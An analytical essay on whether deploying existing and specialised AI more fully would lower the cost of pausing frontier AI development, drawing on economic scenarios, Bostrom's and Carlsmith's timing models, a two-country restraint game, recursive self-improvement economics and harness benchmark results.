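# Lowering the Cost of AI Restraint by Getting More Value from Existing and Specialised Systems

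## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models and replace them with more capable ones every few months. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. Many people think frontier models are improving too fast for safety research to keep up, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace frontier development. The standing objection is that stronger models may bring better medicine, faster science and higher growth, and anyone who holds back goes without those benefits for a while or sees a competitor get them first.

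One reply is that if work on the present AI model yields enough value, holding back the next one should be less of a sacrifice, and more people should be willing to do it. Suppose a company has AI systems that can do the work of thousands of skilled people. It can use them to build the next, stronger model, or to make the present model useful by fitting it to a hospital's records, rebuilding a firm's accounts department around it, or writing the software a chemistry group needs before it can use the model at all.

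This labour already exists. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice, repeats OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Much of that work now goes into building the next models.

*Capability restraint* means deliberately slowing, pausing or steering the development of more capable AI. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways AI labour could support it, including better risk forecasts, help with negotiation, and technology for checking that a rival keeps an agreement. His list doesn't include making existing models more useful. The closest thing he discusses is society's general level of abundance and competence, and he doubts that safety efforts should focus on that.

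*Sub-frontier AI* is AI whose general capability is at or below a level already reached. It includes released models, cheaper successors of equal ability, and *specialised systems*, which serve one domain such as protein structure or weather and have little ability elsewhere. *Value extraction* means getting more benefit from a given level of capability, and the *deployment gap* is the difference between the benefit existing models could deliver and what they deliver now. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns them into products, adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and diffusion, which is the wider social process by which use spreads. Value extraction covers all of these except invention. The boundary is unclear for the *harness*, the software around a model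 that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. Building a harness is ordinary product engineering, but a better one can let the same model do things it could not do before.

### What restraint costs, and whom

The *cost of restraint* is the value an actor expects if development continues, minus the value it expects if development is held back:

$$C = V_{\text{continue}} - V_{\text{hold back}}$$

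The cost of restraint is the value of continuing minus the value of holding back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing is worth 100 to some actor and holding back is worth 60, so restraint costs 40. Now a large deployment effort adds 20 to the value of holding back. If it also adds 20 to the value of continuing, because the hospital tools would exist either way, the cost is still 40. The cost falls only if the effort does some of the job the next model would have done. Continuing might then rise to only 105, and the cost would be 25. But if the new tools make the next model more useful, continuing might rise to 130 and the cost to 50. Economists would call present use and new capability substitutes when the cost falls and complements when it rises. So showing that existing AI could do far more good does not by itself show that the cost of restraint has fallen.

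The result also depends on whose losses are counted. For society, Carlsmith describes the loss in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* as a delay in whatever unique benefits the restrained development would have brought. A cure that a specialised system could find anyway does not count, because it is not unique to that development. He adds that the case for a slowdown gets stronger if people use weaker AI tools during it to reduce other dangers, such as disease or pandemics. He also thinks governments are less likely to adopt a restraint regime that makes no room for benign applications, though he grants that a flat ban would be simpler.

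A company could earn a great deal from its present model and still have other things to lose by holding back. According to 80,000 Hours, every week of delay lets rivals release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Competitors gain roughly a month on a company that pauses for a month today, and they would gain more if AI took over most of the research. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements when a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

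Much of what a state gives up through restraint is *positional advantage*, a benefit that depends on being ahead of a rival rather than on absolute capability. A diagnostic tool is worth the same to a patient whatever models a foreign government has, but the value of a tool for breaking into foreign networks depends on what the rival has. Carlsmith counts losing competitive ground to authoritarian countries among the main ways restraint could do net harm. Better use of existing AI would make a country richer, which helps in any rivalry, but it would not narrow a gap in raw capability.

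The argument is therefore strongest when applied to the costs society bears. But companies, rather than society as a whole, decide whether to start a training run, within whatever limits states set.

### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Existing AI has a lot of unused value.
2. AI labour can release it.
3. Releasing it makes the next model less valuable to whoever decides whether to build it.
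4. That loss of value weakens the pressure to build.
5. The work of releasing it does not itself advance the frontier.

Few people in the debate dispute that existing models have unused value. 80,000 Hours says "we've barely scratched the surface" of today's models and that they alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, though it gives no figures. In 2025 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote that even if development stopped at the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5, then the leading models of OpenAI and Google, law, medicine, education and coding would still face a decade of major change as people worked out how to use the models. AEI, an American think tank, quotes his post and adds that most of the optimistic growth forecasts from banks and consultancies do not assume human-level AI.

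These are informed expectations, not measurements. But if Mollick was right in 2025, a large deployment gap has existed for more than a year while the companies kept building stronger models, so unused value is evidently not enough on its own to produce restraint. That is awkward for the argument but doesn't refute it, because nobody has yet applied AI labour to the gap on the scale imagined in the argument.

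Whether AI labour can release the value depends on what is delaying it. If the obstacle is missing software, AI systems that write software should help a great deal. *AI as Normal Technology* describes other obstacles: a sufficiently disruptive technology may need changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws before it spreads, and it spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. An AI system can draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but getting the staff, the insurers and the regulator to accept them probably takes about as long as it did before.

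The argument looks weakest in its claim that getting more value from existing systems makes the next model less valuable. A firm that has rebuilt its work around one model can often swap in a better one with little effort, so it may want the better one more. Revenue from wider use also pays for training. This would be *rebound*, a rise in total use or investment caused by making something cheaper or more useful. Even a company that valued the next model less might build it anyway because it expects a rival to.

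The work must not advance the frontier, and whether it meets that requirement depends partly on which work is chosen. Connecting a model to a hospital's appointment system doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger model. But better harnesses for long programming tasks could speed up AI research, which consists largely of such tasks.

### A pause aimed only at AI research

Proposals for restraint generally allow existing AI to stay in use. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. A proposal from September 2026 goes much further, arguing that a well-designed pause could *speed up* progress in medicine and science for some years.

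The argument's first premise is that only a narrow slice of AI is dangerous, namely systems applied to recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and to closely related work such as chip design and AI-related coding. Work on business software, mathematical proofs and protein structures falls outside that slice. The second premise is that AI progress is uneven, because a model gets good at whatever its training data and practice environments cover. These take money and skilled labour to produce, so effort spent on one field is unavailable to others. The laboratories currently spend heavily on automated AI research and long programming tasks. If that work were forbidden, the money, staff and computing power could move to biology or materials science.

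The rule would ban work on making models better at improving models, research into the remaining obstacles to general AI, and training environments that teach the kind of long-range strategic skills a system would need to seize power. It would permit specialist systems in mathematics, biology, physics, chemistry and social science. This approach resembles Anthony Aguirre's plan for *Tool AI*, his term for AI that does not combine high generality, high autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that the sacrifices under Aguirre's plan would be more severe than its supporters hope.

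The author concedes that, in the long run, general models would be weaker and other fields would make less progress than they would have at full speed. The author expects other fields to fall behind only after a while, partly because at full speed, laboratories in the middle of self-improvement would outbid them for computing power. Misuse would remain possible, since a strong biology model could help someone design a virus. The author would leave that to existing laws and institutions, as with other technologies, which seems too relaxed for a system built to be exceptionally good at biology.

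The largest concession is that a ban on certain kinds of training is harder to enforce than a cap on big computing facilities. A cap is hard to evade and removes the physical means of training frontier models, while a training ban requires continuous inspection of the data and environments used in every large run. Companies could also argue that a biology model should be trained on machine-learning research because those skills carry over to biology, and the model might then be able to improve itself.

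The author weighs this against a commercial advantage. A general shutdown would destroy the laboratories' business, while the narrow pause would leave them very rich and free to sell anything except self-improving AI. This would remove what may be, in the author's view, their strongest reason to defect.

Getting more value from existing and specialised systems would remove some of the cost of restraint. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a 2026 paper, models how markets might react to a two-year international pause. In its model, frontier laboratories immediately lose about 69 percent of their market value, compared with 12 percent for large American companies outside AI. That pause is harsher than the narrow one because it restricts all powerful data centres. Still, much of a laboratory's valuation depends on models it has not built yet, and being allowed to keep selling biology software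 would not replace all of that value.

### How much growth would a freeze cost?

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, dated 1 September 2026, Guthmann framed the issue as something measurable in principle. He supposed that the weights of a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra become public and frontier training stops. Teams may still fine-tune the model each year, using perhaps a hundredth of the computing power used to train it. They may also improve harnesses and interfaces, reorganise companies around the model, and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asked how much lower GDP growth would be after 1, 5 and *n* years, and how much more slowly capabilities would grow. He wrote that he had seen no great analysis of this. Because this scenario makes the model public, it isolates the cost to society; the company that built the model would lose far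 more.

No direct answer had been found by early October 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a related problem, the trade-off between a cap on monthly catastrophe risk and a cap on how late each capability may arrive, but it measures months of delay rather than lost growth.

*Financial costs of an AI pause*, which predates Guthmann's post, comes closer because it includes the share of AI's near-term value that requires new frontier training. With that share in the middle of its range, the modelled S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent when the pause begins. It falls 22.2 percent if most of the value comes from existing models, and 31.2 percent if most requires new training. So even assuming a large deployment gap reduces the loss by only about a fifth. The length of the pause hardly changes the result (27.5 percent for one year, 29.6 percent for four), which makes it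 a poor guide to cost per year. Investors in the model seem to react mainly to what follows the pause, since the model assumes that regulation then holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. Share prices also measure shareholders' losses, which can differ greatly from everyone else's.

The best starting point for estimating how a freeze would affect output is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. It does not model a pause, but it separates three factors that a freeze would affect differently: the share of work that AI can help with, how much of that work people actually do with AI, and the productivity gain each time. Multiplying the three gives a crude figure somewhat below the GDP effects in the paper's scenarios. The last two rows of the table are guesses at the effect of a freeze, made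 by the same multiplication and scaled up to correct for that gap. They do not come from the paper.

| Case in 2030 | Share of work affected | Share of it done with AI | Gain (log) | Product | GDP above a no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 24% | 32.4% |
| Freeze, affected work stays at mid-2026 level | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.5% | roughly 3–4% |
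| Freeze, affected work still widens | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 9% | roughly 12–14% |

Both freeze rows hold the gain at 0.30, or about 35 percent more output per task, and assume very fast adoption. One assumes that today's models could help with half of all work, given enough adaptation, and the other that they could help only with the seventh where Korinek and colleagues find significant use now. If half is right, a frozen model in wide use would exceed the result of the paper's substantial scenario, in which capabilities keep improving but adoption is slower. It would still reach only about two-fifths of the result of the extreme scenario.

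Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, considers a stricter limit over a longer period. He compares a world that allows AI only as an assistant with one that allows autonomous agents able to replace workers and researchers. He estimates that the agents add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth on average up to 2045, with a median of 2.6. Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems, and his model makes the assistant-only economy grow slowly by having human population growth limit it. The assistant-only world also differs from a freeze in 2026, because assistants keep improving in his model and a freeze would leave many working agents in place.

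All these figures depend on what the missing models would have done, and forecasts of that differ enormously. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is growing by 15.4 percent a year in 2030. The economists whose forecasts appear in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* had to assume a scenario at least as dramatic, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Yet their median forecast for annual growth was 3.5 percent by 2050.

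## Formal models of the cost of waiting

A little algebra makes the difference between substitutes and complements exact. Let $V(k, d)$ be the value society gets from AI at capability $k$ and deployment $d$, where $d$ covers adoption, better tools and reorganised work. Capability now stands at $k_0$, and continued development would take it to $k_1$. If people would deploy AI equally widely in both cases, the cost of staying at $k_0$ is

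$$C(d) = V(k_1, d) - V(k_0, d)$$

A bit more deployment changes that cost by the extra value it creates with the stronger model, minus the extra value it creates with the present one:

$$C'(d) = \frac{\partial V(k_1, d)}{\partial d} - \frac{\partial V(k_0, d)}{\partial d}$$

So the cost falls only if extra deployment is worth less with the stronger model than with the present one, meaning that capability and deployment are substitutes. If $V = k + d$, extra deployment adds the same value with either model, and the cost does not change. If $V = kd$, each new user gains in proportion to the model's capability, so the cost rises with every user.

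Both of those functions let value grow forever, whereas many practical uses have a ceiling. Once a pharmacy's software catches nearly every dangerous drug combination, a cleverer model can't catch many more. A simple function with a ceiling is

$$V = 1 - e^{-2kd}$$

where $V$ is the share of some fixed set of problems that AI has solved. Take $k_0 = 1$ for the present model and $k_1 = 2$ for the next one. The numbers are invented and only the shape matters.

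| Deployment $d$ | Value, present model | Value, stronger model | Cost of holding back | Cost as share of stronger model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 40% |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 12% |

The cost is 0.22 at $d = 0.2$, peaks at 0.25 near $d = 0.35$, where the present model has solved half the problems, and falls to 0.12 at $d = 1$. At first both models leave most of the problems unsolved, and each new user adds more value with the stronger one. Later the stronger model has few problems left to solve. Getting more value from existing models can therefore raise the cost of restraint before lowering it.

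This is awkward for the argument, which starts from the claim that existing AI has a lot of unused value. If the deployment gap is large, the world is probably near the top of the table, where extracting more value from existing systems increases the absolute loss from holding back. The point at which further extraction starts to reduce that loss will also differ between fields. The value of AI in checking prescriptions probably has a low ceiling, while in basic research it may have none. The last column is more favourable to the argument, because the share of AI's potential value forgone falls at every step, even where the absolute loss rises.

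The cost of waiting falls if restraint frees labour for deployment. Suppose the world that continues stays at $d = 0.2$ because its AI workers are busy building the next model, while the world that holds back moves those workers to deployment and reaches $d = 0.3$. The cost drops from 0.22 to 0.10. At $d = 0.4$ it disappears, because in this function doubling deployment exactly offsets having half the capability. Nobody has shown that this exact trade-off holds in real uses. This is the most favourable version of the argument, but it depends on deployment that would not have happened otherwise, so a company rich enough to do both jobs at once gets no such saving.

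### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures value in years of life and counts only the interests of people now alive. He considers both AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would do such work far better than people, without distinguishing sharply between them. In his model, AI-driven medicine cures ageing if a launch goes well, and everyone dies if it goes badly.

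In his simplest case the choice is between launching at once and never launching. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if the probability $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is a person's chance of dying each year before AGI, and $m_1$ is that chance after a successful launch. The weights $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant yearly chance of death $m$, life expectancy is $1/m$, so the condition compares $q_0/m_0$ years of present life with a $(1 - x)$ chance of $q_1/m_1$ years.

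Bostrom sets remaining life expectancy at 40 years today and 1,400 years after a successful launch. The second figure is about how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If life is equally good before and after, launching is worth it at any risk below 97%.

Sub-frontier AI could affect this condition by helping people live longer or better without AGI. If AGI would bring 1,400 years of life, even doubling present life expectancy from 40 to 80 years only lowers the threshold from 97% to 94%. But if AGI would bring only 60 years, the threshold starts at 33%, and raising present life expectancy from 40 to 50 years lowers it to 17%. Making present life a quarter better would have the same effect, since only the ratio $q_0/m_0$ matters.

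That last calculation assumes that the ten years gained from the new treatments would not add to the total with AGI. If the treatments added ten years in both cases, making 50 without AGI and 70 with it, the threshold would fall only from 33% to 29%. So the substitutes condition matters here too, and the threshold falls substantially only when existing AI does part of what AGI would have done.

### Launching now or later

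Launch-or-never is a poor description of a pause, though. A pause ends, and whoever survives it still gets the benefits. Bostrom's second model therefore asks when to launch. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and suppose safety work lowers the risk at a continuous rate $r$. Expected remaining years of life with a launch at time $t$ are

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

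The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. The best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or immediately, if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less.

In the tabulated results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching immediately is better.

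This version is much more sensitive to what happens before AGI. The table shows the best delay when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The 40-year column is from Bostrom's paper, and the 80-year column is a new calculation using his formulas with life expectancy doubled.

| Risk today | Other assumptions | Best delay, 40 years of life left | Best delay, 80 years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
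| 20% | Life equally good after AGI, no discounting | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 50% | Life equally good after AGI, no discounting | 9.4 years | 15.3 years |
| 20% | Life twice as good after AGI, 3% discount rate | None | 10 months |
| 50% | Life twice as good after AGI, 3% discount rate | 6.7 years | 9.5 years |

A 3% discount rate means valuing each future year 3% less than the year before it. Doubling life expectancy barely moved the launch-or-never threshold because refusing AGI forever still means losing centuries of life. In the timing model, waiting a year means risking death during that year, and doubling life expectancy halves this risk. Existing AI won't soon double anyone's life expectancy, and a gain of four years instead of forty would lengthen the 9.4-year delay to about 10.1 years.

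The timing model also implies that longer lives do more than better lives to lower the cost of waiting. As life after AGI becomes ever more attractive, Bostrom finds that the risk below which an immediate launch is best rises only to a limit of

$$\frac{m_0 + \rho}{m_0 + \rho + r}$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. With his 40-year figure, a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the limit is 34%. However wonderful the prize, it is still worth waiting if the risk is above that. But the quality of present life has dropped out of the expression altogether, and $m_0$ has not. If the prize is that large, software that makes work pleasanter or goods cheaper does nothing for the case for waiting, while a treatment that keeps people alive still helps.

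### If deaths fall before AGI arrives

Bostrom examines this possibility in a more elaborate model with two phases. The first lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment. He assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study. Progress is fastest for the first weeks or months, somewhat slower for about a year after that, and then slows further until it almost stops. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

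He then supposes that mortality falls at the start of the pause to 1 in 1,400 per year, the rate he otherwise expects only after a successful launch. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause gets longer, "but not dramatically so", partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because discounting still makes later benefits worth less. Before mortality falls, the yearly loss from waiting is 5.5%, made up of a 2.5% chance of death and 3% discounting. Afterwards it is about 3.1%, a reduction of less than half.

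With a 1.5% discount rate, the same sum falls from 4% to about 1.6% and the waits become long, especially where the initial risk was so high that it remains worrying after the early gains. Even then, people would not wait forever. Bostrom notes that even if nobody died, launching AGI before very long could still be best, provided that life afterwards would be much better, people discount the future somewhat, and safety keeps improving.

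A firm expectation of lower mortality raises life expectancy at once, even before mortality falls. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then delay AGI for 50 years and face a lower risk of death than they would from waiting 10 years under present conditions. This is encouraging for the argument about existing AI, because a credible programme of medical research might lower the cost of waiting well before it lowered anyone's chance of dying.

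Bostrom doubts that mortality will fall sharply soon. Most people who die now die of age-related and other medical problems, so the fall would have to come through medicine, and new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach the whole world. AI can shorten some of this, but it can't make a five-year trial of an anti-ageing drug take six months. Bostrom thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He also thinks mortality is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the time AGI becomes possible, partly because specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new biological weapons. Specialised systems could therefore raise the cost of waiting as well as lower it.

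Bostrom also concludes that in many of his scenarios it is best to speed up the first phase and save the pause for the end, because safety work goes fastest with the real system in hand. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On this view, restraint at the present frontier comes too early, no matter how far value extraction reduces the losses from waiting. That conclusion depends heavily on the burst of safety progress he assumes, and on someone being willing and able to stop once AGI is ready. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in a critical essay titled *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent.

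### A lower bar for delay

In a March 2026 essay, Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's model but is more favorable to waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worth it as long as safety work in that year lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this reduction would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

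In Bostrom's example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which is well above Carlsmith's threshold.

Bostrom and Carlsmith differ partly because they count deaths differently. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying. Applied to 8 billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the true number. Most people die late in life, and the only deaths that count against a pause of two or three years are those that occur during it. For short delays, Carlsmith's 0.75% therefore seems the better figure, and Bostrom's constant rate overstates the harm of waiting. The error shrinks as the pause gets longer and today's population ages.

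Weaker AI tools could strengthen the case for delay by reducing these background risks in the meantime, and the same arithmetic shows by how much. If the tools prevented a tenth of all deaths, they would save 6 million lives a year and lower the bar from 0.75 points to about 0.68. That change is negligible next to a yearly safety gain of 5 points, but it would matter later, once the easy safety research was finished and each further year brought gains close to the bar. In this model, better use of existing AI mostly affects how long a pause should last and adds little to the case for starting one.

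Which tools help most depends on whose interests count. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission". On that view, the 0.1% risk of catastrophe matters more. Disease surveillance, vaccine platforms and better defences against engineered viruses would then reduce the cost of waiting, since they protect civilisation as a whole. A new heart drug would save many lives but do little to protect civilisation. Bostrom counts only people now alive, which reverses the ranking.

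Some pauses would not meet this bar. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would hold back AI even if the risk of catastrophe were 1% or less, without asking how fast it is falling. A 1% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by only 0.1 percentage points in the first year, which is less than the death rate and equal to his estimate of the background risk of catastrophe. He thinks the danger of biological catastrophe may rise significantly as AI gives more people the relevant skills, and defences may not keep up. Wide deployment of capable models could add to that danger. But he also doubts that the first years after superintelligence would be safe, so launching it might remove less of the background risk than these models assume.

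### Two countries

The models so far assume a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch. With rivals, the cost of restraint also depends on what the other side does. Carlsmith shows why an AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

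In his example, a country believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of a world order in which it holds power. If its rival builds it first, the country expects a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of a world order run by the rival. If neither rushes, it puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and it values the resulting world order somewhere between the other two.

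A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, because getting there first lowers the chance of extinction and leaves it with a better world if it survives. If the rival holds back, however, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a better position afterwards. If surviving in charge is worth 1 and surviving under the shared order is worth $w$, rushing is worth 0.5 and restraint is worth $0.9w$, so restraint is better whenever $w$ is above about 0.56. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint can hold without enforcement once both expect it.

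Carlsmith also warns that some actors may not believe in the danger at all and would rush regardless. Governments' actual beliefs about the risk may be far from his numbers.

Where does the benefit of existing AI come in? A constructed example with a less frightened country makes this easier to see. Say that rushing alone carries a 20% risk and pays 1 on survival, so it is worth 0.8. Mutual restraint carries a 10% risk and pays $0.7 + s$, where $s$ is the benefit from sub-frontier AI. If only countries that hold back receive $s$, restraint wins when

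$$0.9\,(0.7 + s) > 0.8$$

which requires $s$ above 0.19. That is a fifth of the value of winning the race outright, a lot to ask of better software and specialised science but not absurd. If the country that rushes receives $s$ as well, the condition becomes

$$0.9\,(0.7 + s) > 0.8\,(1 + s)$$

and $s$ must exceed 1.7. Existing AI would have to be worth almost twice as much as winning. The requirement jumps because a benefit available either way only gives the country more to lose, and the difference in survival between the two choices is just 10 percentage points.

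In between, let the country that rushes keep a share $\varphi$ of the benefit. Restraint then needs $s > 0.17/(0.9 - 0.8\varphi)$.

| Share of $s$ that the rushing country also gets | $s$ needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.34 |
| 75% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.7 |

Losing half of the exclusivity does little damage; most of it comes as the last of the exclusivity disappears. A country that rushes might miss out on $s$ for two reasons. First, partners in an agreement could share models, data and computing power only with those who keep to it. This would be difficult with software, which is easy to copy, and withholding medicine would be ugly. Second, a country with the stronger system might get the same benefits from it anyway, so sub-frontier AI would add little. This is substitution again. A cancer treatment that superintelligence would have found within a month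 gives the winner of the race almost nothing extra, but the country that held back would otherwise lack it.

Raising a country's estimate of the danger can have the same effect as raising $s$, probably with fewer resources. In this example, a country that raised its estimate of the risk of rushing from 20% to just over 37% would hold back even with $s$ at zero. At Carlsmith's 50%, a shared order worth 0.7 is better than rushing, even without any help from existing AI. A large $s$ matters mainly for countries that think the race is fairly safe. It can also lower the confidence each country needs in its rival's restraint, but it does less for a country whose rival has already started, because that country's chance of survival then depends largely on the rival.

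### Which uses feed back into AI research

All these models assume that the benefit of existing AI has no effect on how fast the frontier moves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

In their model, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves. They then split AI's abilities into two kinds. What they call narrow capability, $C_1$, helps find better algorithms. Broad capability, $C_2$, raises economic output. Progress in algorithms accelerates on its own if

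$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in its subscript rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The second measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI better at research and AI then finds further improvements. The condition doesn't include $C_2$.

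A specialised system such as a protein-structure model is narrow in the everyday sense, but it counts as broad capability here because it produces science and medicine without helping anyone train a better model. A general coding agent can do far more things, but its skill at AI research counts as part of $C_1$.

This gives some theoretical support to the pause aimed only at AI research, since work on $C_2$ does not affect the feedback loop. But Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think it plausible that AI would advance together across tasks whose results are easy to check, including algorithm optimisation and much of mathematics and programming. The narrow pause would permit specialist systems for mathematics, which may affect the loop more than a protein model does. Much of value extraction also consists of writing software, and some of the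 skill a coding agent gains from being trained to do that better would probably carry over to AI research.

Broad uses of AI can also advance the frontier through the money they generate. When the researchers let output vary, higher output pays for more computing power and generates more data, and both raise capability. This loop can run through a whole economy or through one company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the company version is already happening. A strong enough loop could sustain an acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to AI research. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the research loop. In the short run, deployment might slow the frontier a little, because chips serving customers aren't running experiments, but only until the revenue buys more chips.

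Their tentative calibration suggests that the financial route matters more for now. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many tests. For progress to accelerate by itself, a one-point gain in that score would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and they say it has been rising. Both numbers are very uncertain, but if the true value is still below the threshold, developers need ever more staff, data and computing power to keep up the pace of research, and all of these cost money.

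Whether a use of an AI system is harmless therefore depends partly on what the system's seller is allowed to do with the revenue. Sales of a hospital system or a protein model could help fund a larger training run for the next frontier model, even if nobody used the product for AI research. An enforced limit on frontier training would prevent this, however much the product earned.

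## Experiments that get more out of an unchanged model

In the formal models, labour can raise deployment without raising capability. Experiments can test part of this by holding one AI model fixed, changing only how people use it, and measuring how much the results improve.

The easiest change is to the prompt, the text a model receives. A user can give clearer instructions, add a few worked examples or ask the model to reason before it answers. A model can also use tools. It writes a request, such as a search query or a few lines of code, ordinary software runs the request, and the result goes back into the model's input. A harness turns this into a loop. In ReAct, a simple, common design, the model reasons about the next step, takes one action, reads the result and repeats until it has an answer. More elaborate harnesses make the model write a plan first, or call it again to check its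 work. Users can also use more computation per answer by letting the model reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best attempt.

Fine-tuning is a borderline case because it trains the model further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Guthmann's imagined freeze would allow it.

In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put published results for such methods on a common scale. Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model trained with computing power $C$, and $P^*(C)$ the score of the same model with some enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number $g$ that satisfies

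$$P(gC) = P^*(C)$$

A gain of 5 means the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the computing power. Most of the enhancements surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the survey included no new experiments, and companies have since built many of these methods into training, so today's systems already have part of the gain.

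### One model, two scores

The best-known recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls and the goal by trying actions. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions that takes, compared with people playing for the first time.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's September 2026 model under two harnesses at each reasoning-effort setting.

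| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results under each harness. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less.

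The harnesses differ mainly in what information they retain. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long history by summarising it.

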